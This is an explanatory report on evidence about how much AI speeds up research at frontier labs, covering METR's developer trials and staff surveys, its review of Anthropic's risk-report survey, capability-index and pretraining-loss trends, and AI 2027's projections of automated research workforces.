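METR's sample was not random either. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and others came from its staff and their professional networks. People who used AI more reported larger gains, which could mean that practice makes AI more useful or that people who believe in AI use it more. Either way, a survey of a lab's heaviest users will give a higher figure than a survey of all its staff.

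METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate AI's benefits, and may have corrected for it, perhaps too much. They may also do work that AI helps with less.

METR examined the seven people who claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others, whose accounts didn't match its impression of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

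This is a reason to doubt the informal reports of 12-fold gains at Anthropic, but not a strong one, because the seven people answered in early 2026 and Anthropic's staff had newer models by autumn. METR also thinks average gains of the size it found are plausible. Its median respondent estimated the uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

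As another check, METR asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. This suggests respondents found the tools useful, but METR treats it as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of extra work goes to the employer.

#### Output and research progress

Even an accurate estimate of individual output would not show how much faster a lab's research is going, because that also depends on compute. The lab's speedup could be smaller than individual estimates if researchers repeat each other's work, or larger if agents contribute research that no employee counts as their own output. METR acknowledges that its survey covers none of this.

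METR recommends that labs running their own surveys ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or people who study productivity as well as the staff doing the work. Managers can compare what several people produce, although they may know less about how long each task would have taken without AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR's best-known evidence on self-reports comes from a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers, paid $150 an hour, worked on their own projects between February and June 2025. Developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Comparing the two groups of tasks gives the effect of AI, so nobody has to guess how long a task would have taken without it.

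In a February update, METR (2026) restated an earlier trial's finding that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them about 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them about 20%.

The developers knew their code well, so they had less to gain from an assistant that didn't know it. The projects were also large and complicated, with many unwritten conventions. Most developers had less than 50 hours of practice with the AI tool.

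METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were useless in general, especially because it had recently published research showing that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The slowdown applied to particular developers using early-2025 tools, and models have improved greatly since then.

The gap between how much developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect may be a more lasting finding than the slowdown itself. Anthropic argued that its staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of tasks that slowed down the developers in METR's trial. This is a good reason to think that Claude helps Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't show that they can judge how much.

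The developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their estimates of 4 and 12 times would fall to 2.7 and 8, which are still large uplifts. This correction is very rough, because people may make larger errors when the gains are larger, or become better judges with practice.

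### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The method was the same, except that METR paid $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
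| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The results suggest an improvement, especially among the returning developers, but both newer intervals include no effect. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, mainly because more developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, so the trial lost people who expected the most from AI. The lower pay probably made this worse.

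Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined also said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2 hours.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. The full list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI saves almost half the time. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no saving.

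Some developers were also less likely to finish a task METR had assigned them if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Agents also made it harder to record time, since a developer could work on something else while an agent ran.

For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower than the true speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, deliberately using values that favored a large speedup. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% for METR's overall result. Still, this kind of adjustment extrapolates from the developers who took part, and those who refused may have been quite different.

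Neither trial included staff at frontier labs using unreleased models. The models that Anthropic's staff used in autumn 2026 were also about a year newer than those in the second trial. The trials are therefore weak evidence about the uplift at Anthropic today, but better evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

### Comparing one model with another

In November 2026, METR tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants worked on speeding up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work.

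Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a speedup of 1.8. This makes it more believable that staff estimates at Anthropic could have doubled between the Opus surveys and the Mythos Preview poll. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't avoid tasks where AI helps most or choose easier work.

However, this was a small test of the method on a single task that favors AI. A program can time a script after every change, and Claude has made some of its largest gains on problems of this kind. A model that speeds up this task by 1.8 times may do much less for someone deciding which experiment to run. METR also counted only the time people spent working, so an agent that can run for longer unattended would score better even if it took just as long to finish the task.

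The design also measures only the difference between two models, not the total effect of AI. Researchers could repeat it for each new model and multiply the results, so that three successive speedups of 1.8 would give a combined speedup of about 5.8. To measure the total speedup from AI, they would still need one trial in which people work without it.

### The survey behind a risk report

Staff surveys can mislead in ways other than overestimating AI's usefulness. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model was not too capable.

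METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it, Anthropic could not have concluded from this question that the risk was very low.

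Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. METR said the accurate summary was that 15 put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

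METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges.

The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction, because employees could easily infer which answer the company expected. Anthropic told them in the introduction that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

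METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor problems. It considered the 50% option a significant problem, as well as Anthropic's reliance on people's ability to judge how AI affects their work. METR's trials had given it reason to doubt that ability. It was particularly skeptical that employees who had used the model only briefly could judge what it might do with better tools.

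METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this mostly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's original report to rely on.

Anthropic had seen METR's main criticisms by late March and a draft of the review in April. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report to say that one employee had not directly answered and that the question assumed only "modest" improvements. METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect these corrections but recommended that readers use the original. Both versions objected to the 50% option and the survey's framing, which correcting the report could not fix. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an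 option below 1% or a blank space for any percentage.

Anthropic gave METR much more evidence for its next review, including a private version of the August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

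## Outside measurement of whether AI speeds up model development

If AI makes research at a frontier lab much faster, the lab's models should also improve faster. Outsiders can try to measure this rather than ask people to imagine working without AI. METR made the most thorough attempt so far in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text, which allows a rougher check on that company.

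### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

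The data covered both main stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it practices tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. METR's description of the material, quoted by Mowshowitz, also lists Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

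Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its public release, which doesn't work for a model the company never releases. The internal dates let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the people best placed to predict the result had expected a lower one. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

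### The capability index

A single benchmark is of little use for measuring progress over several years, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. In simplified form, it assumes that a model with capability *C* gets this share of a benchmark right:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

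Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 0.1, the same 20-point gain on the index might raise a model's score from 88% to 98% on a benchmark that is already easy for it, and from 12% to 50% on a much harder one.

METR used Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. dprkay (2026) puts the later rate at about 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments that includes a reanalysis of METR's chart. METR's main estimate is that the rate increased by a factor of 1.9, which would make the earlier rate about 15 points a year.

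| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty. Brinsa reports that changing the difficulty assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

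The assumption matters so much because the best models now get most tasks right. Improving from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes a small gain in capability if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large gain if they are far harder. The scores don't show which is true, so the assumption affects how far apart models appear at the top of the scale, where all the recent ones are.

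METR gave two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.4 would be the better estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that adding other developers' models distorts the comparison, which would favor 1.9. It is unclear which explanation is right, so an acceleration well below two is hard to rule out from the index alone.

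### Other explanations for the faster rise

A one-time jump can look like a lasting acceleration. If a lab's index normally rises 15 points a year and releasing a much larger model adds an extra 10, the index rises 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual rate, and then goes back to rising 15 a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raised this possibility because leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's previous biggest. The analysis also suggested that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's index relative to Epoch AI's independent one.

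METR used newer unreleased models to test whether Mythos Preview was a single jump, in which case later models should have returned to the old slope. With those models included, METR found a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added. In dprkay's reanalysis, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points well. That would still be a large acceleration, though dprkay's trend lines leave out Anthropic's Sonnet models.

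The starting period also affects the result. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

In a forum comment posted after METR's report, nostalgebraist accepts the change in slope but questions its cause (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024). nostalgebraist points out that frontier progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. OpenAI was responsible for that acceleration, which came when it introduced reasoning models, trained with large amounts of RL to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but one of similar size in late 2025, so Anthropic might have adopted the same method later.

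This is a serious objection to any argument that relies only on the index, because OpenAI's experience shows that a lab's progress can double in speed and stay at that speed without much help from AI. It also fits part of METR's conclusion, that non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. METR had Anthropic's figures on RL when it made its judgment, while nostalgebraist had only public data.

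### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, and that growth had not sped up. More compute makes models better, but steady growth in compute adds about the same amount to the index every year, so it can't make the index rise faster.

Compute would also have had to grow much faster. Suppose that half of progress used to come from training compute, which grew fourfold a year, and half from better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, compute's contribution would have to triple for overall progress to double, which means compute growing 64-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4). METR would probably have noticed growth that fast.

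It is much harder to separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring, more compute for experiments, and new methods such as RL. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, but METR's account is mainly about AI helping people.

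The 80% can also be read in slightly different ways. If it means AI's share of the increase in speed, and progress is now twice as fast, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the same figure and conclude that progress is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The same calculation gives a speedup from AI of 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3.

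### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the assessment. METR kept control of its conclusions, and could tell readers that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

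The redactions include METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. The public can therefore partly check the calculation of 1.9 but not the 80%, which matters more for judging the effect of AI agents. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

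The missing evidence probably would not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Another group of experts with the same evidence might have arrived at 50% or 95%.

### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger who read all 186 pages thought the company was less convinced of this than before, because Claude had reached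 the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

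Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, and it matters only because Anthropic had chosen 2 as the threshold.

That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling risks as its models improve. Cotra describes two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version that took effect in July 2026:

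- Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- This is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its review of the August report, METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's assessment the same week and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

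The answer depends partly on how one reads the policy. METR's central estimate of about two only just satisfies the first condition. It compares Anthropic's progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, not with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped. The multiple would be lower if Anthropic improved faster than that average during an earlier period, and higher if AI was already contributing in 2025, because the true baseline would then be slower. METR's finding also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

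The second condition is even less precise. On METR's central figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times faster, so Anthropic could still say that AI had not doubled its speed. But the policy only requires that AI be a plausible explanation for the doubling, and METR's guess of 80% seems to meet that. An investor document does not help much in deciding whether the condition is met, because companies have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic commits itself to very little by writing "may".

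### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, used its result to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Cotra argues that if AI doubles the speed of overall progress, it must multiply researchers' effective labor by much more than two, because progress depends on more than labor.

#### Algorithms

A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the lab uses it. Cotra multiplies the two to get "effective compute". An algorithm that halves the compute needed to reach a given result is therefore worth as much as twice the chips. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) add. Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, making overall progress *m* times faster requires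 algorithms to improve

*r* = 1 + (*m* − 1) / *s*

times faster. With *m* = 2, *r* is 3 if algorithms used to supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

This step assumes that if models gain AECI points twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. That may be wrong at the top of the scale, where the size of a point depends on assumptions about task difficulty. The step also treats very different improvements as interchangeable. A lab that discovers how to use RL well may gain a lot at once, then find that the next gains are much harder.

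#### Labor and experiments

The next step has the same form as Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, but Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weight. The speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to

labor^α × experiment compute^(1−α)

with α = 0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve *r* times faster takes *r*^(1/α) times as much labor. At α = 0.5 this is *r* squared, so 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. The answer changes a great deal with α:

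| Weight on labor, α | Labor needed for algorithms to improve 2 times faster | Labor needed for 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's rough rule) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

The table assumes that experiment compute has not grown faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, a slightly different quantity. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend predicted, the labor needed at α = 0.5 would fall by half, to between 2 and 4.5 times. Hiring beyond the old trend would also supply some of the extra labor without AI.

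A Cobb-Douglas model also assumes that labor can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5 instead of 1, with equal weights, even infinite labor could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up by about that much or more, so either compute is a weaker bottleneck than this elasticity implies or AI is not responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the result evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra labor barely helps. But he thinks compute could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace, because some algorithms may only work, or only show their value, in larger training runs, and researchers can't find those sooner by thinking faster.

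METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but wasn't confident about this.

#### Ideas get harder to find

Cotra's last step raises the figure from 4–9 to about 10. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. A lab normally keeps up by hiring people and buying more compute. When AI speeds up progress, the lab uses up the easy ideas faster, but hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labor to maintain the new pace.

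For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency normally doubles twice a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast as usual. After six months the lab has made 1.5 more doublings than it normally would. If each extra doubling makes the next one take 20% more research effort, the lab needs about 1.3 times the effort. At α = 0.5, that requires 1.7 times the labor, so an initial uplift of 6.25 would have to grow to about 11.

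The size of this effect depends on how long AI has been the main cause of the acceleration, and METR thought other factors were important in late 2025. If most of AI's contribution came after the spring of 2026, the lab has used up fewer easy ideas and the adjustment should be smaller. Davidson adds that some of the acceleration may have come from improvements becoming *easier* to find, which is the opposite of what Cotra's last step assumes. A new method like RL can make many easy improvements available. If AI caused less of the acceleration, then easier improvements or other inputs, such as hiring, must have caused more of it.

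#### How far to trust the answer

Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain, and the largest source of error may be the acceleration figure it starts from. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR found when it included all developers, and AI causes 80% of it, then AI makes progress about 1.3 times faster. With algorithms supplying half to two-thirds of past progress, they would need to improve about 1.5 to 1.6 times faster, which would take only 2.1 to 2.6 times the labor before the last adjustment. This range is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter, which came from a different kind of data.

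Cotra notes that 10 is also close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Brinsa explains that these reports came from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Plausible inputs to Cotra's calculation give anything from about 2 to well over 10, so the agreement adds little evidence. The calculation is more useful for showing that, under most of these assumptions, an uplift of 2 for each researcher would be too small to double progress on its own.

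### OpenAI's pretraining loss

No outside group appears to have done a similar assessment of AI's effect on research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But in November 2026 OpenAI published the results of thirteen of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a single test of prediction. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the data in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He recognized that the data would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

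The test measures pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, while one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. OpenAI kept a sample of its own codebase out of training and tested all thirteen models on it.

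*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. The second line is fitted to a few models released within less than a year, so the multiple is much less certain than it looks. It also can't be compared directly with the doubling at Anthropic, which was measured in points on a capability index rather than points of loss.

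#### Stored-up research

The sudden change could have a fairly ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another series of forum comments, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it had been unable to use earlier. The loss would then fall quickly even if AI contributed nothing. Another large training run could have followed within the five or six months before the next big model.

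gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the slow improvement before 2026 well. It would also mean that the old rate was unusually low, which makes the new one look more impressive by comparison.

The timing also makes it unlikely that agents caused the initial change. OpenAI's median researcher still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and the company must have done most of the research behind a model released in February or March before 2026. Agents could have contributed more to models released later in the year, but the loss record doesn't separate their contribution from that of human researchers.

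#### What loss leaves out

Loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns from RL, and a lab can make large gains that way. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from RL.

The reverse also seems to have happened. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend, but ECI and METR's own capability index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed in a December note. They suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which affects capability scores but not loss. The explanation is only a hypothesis,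 and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful in AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model's lower loss might reflect improvements that existing tests miss, or it might make little difference to the work researchers want models to do.

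Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to Pachocki's proposal that labs use loss to set shared limits on AI development. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that loss doesn't depend on RL.

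Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. In his view, then, AI's largest effect on pretraining is still to come, which is another reason not to treat the fall in loss since February as a measure of what agents have already done. OpenAI could show how much of the fall came from better algorithms by publishing the training compute for each of the thirteen models, or by training small models with its 2024 and 2026 methods on equal compute. Measuring the agents' share of the algorithmic progress would also require checking OpenAI's research records to see whether people or agents came up with each improvement.

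## What scenarios projected for automated workforces

Three forecasts from 2024 and 2025 estimated how many AI workers a frontier lab might have by about 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected up to 100 million automated researchers, Dario Amodei projected millions of copies, and the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 projected a few hundred thousand. The first two figures are estimates of how many copies a lab could run if it used a large part of its chips for them. The AI 2027 figure is how many copies a fictional lab actually runs, using a small part of its chips.

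| Forecast | Date in the forecast | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | About 2027 | 100 million human equivalents | 1 | Half of tens of millions of chips |
| Amodei, October 2024 | As early as 2026 | Millions | 10 to 100 | The chips that trained the model |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 6% of the company's compute |
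| AI 2027, April 2025 | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 6% of the company's compute |

### The stages of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which leads its competitors by a few months. Each stage of the scenario has a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run.

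| Date in the scenario | Model | AI workforce | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | No number given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | "Thousands" of automated researchers by March | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 250,000 copies | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman researcher | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 50 |
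| November 2027, "race" ending | Agent-5 | 400,000 copies | No number given |

The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which the authors think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times faster.

In March 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal. A footnote implies 25,000 coders instead, because it counts about eight copies per coder. Both figures give OpenBrain the coding labor of roughly a million people, but its algorithms improve only 4 times faster. *AI 2027* attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because Agent-3 is still poor at "research taste", the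 judgment of what to study and which experiments to run.

Most of the later acceleration comes from better models rather than more copies. Between March and September, the number of copies rises by half and their speed by two-thirds, so the total amount of thinking goes up 2.5 times, while the multiplier goes up 12.5 times. Agent-4 can do all the research, including the parts that held Agent-3 back, and by then the main bottleneck is compute for experiments.

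### From chips to copies

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) forecasts the computing power available to run the copies, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Dean expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, when the leading company would have 15–20% of it.

In the first quarter of 2027, the company has about 7 million H100-equivalents on average. It uses 6% of them, or about 400,000, to run AI researchers. Dean assumes that this compute comes mostly from specialized inference chips, each with the processing power of 100 H100s, so there are about 4,000 chips.

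The number of copies that fit on a chip depends mainly on memory. Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 of the chip's 17.8 terabytes. After a reserve for other uses, about 11 terabytes remain for the copies' working memory. A copy that has 20,000 tokens of text in its context needs about 25 gigabytes, so one chip can hold 440 copies. The chip has to read about 16 terabytes from memory to produce one token for each copy. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 720 / 16 = 45 tokens a second.

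At that setting, 4,000 chips would run almost 1.8 million copies. A lab that wanted speed could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and have it serve only ten copies. The same 4,000 chips would then run 4,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Dean picks a point in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each, and calls the choice naive speculation.

The scenario itself has fewer, faster copies in March 2027, with 200,000 running at 30 times human speed. They would do about as much thinking as 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed, which is roughly the speed Dean gives, so a forecast of the number of copies is of little use without their speed.

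The 6% share is less well supported than the number of chips. Dean calls the forecasts of chip production and ownership uncertain but informed, and the breakdown of how the company uses its chips a best guess.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
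| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean estimated that OpenAI's internal use in 2024 came to about 16 minutes of model output per employee per day. Dean projected that the share of computing power used this way would grow sixfold but stop at 6%, because by 2027 the company would have plenty of AI labor and would rather use additional chips for experiments.

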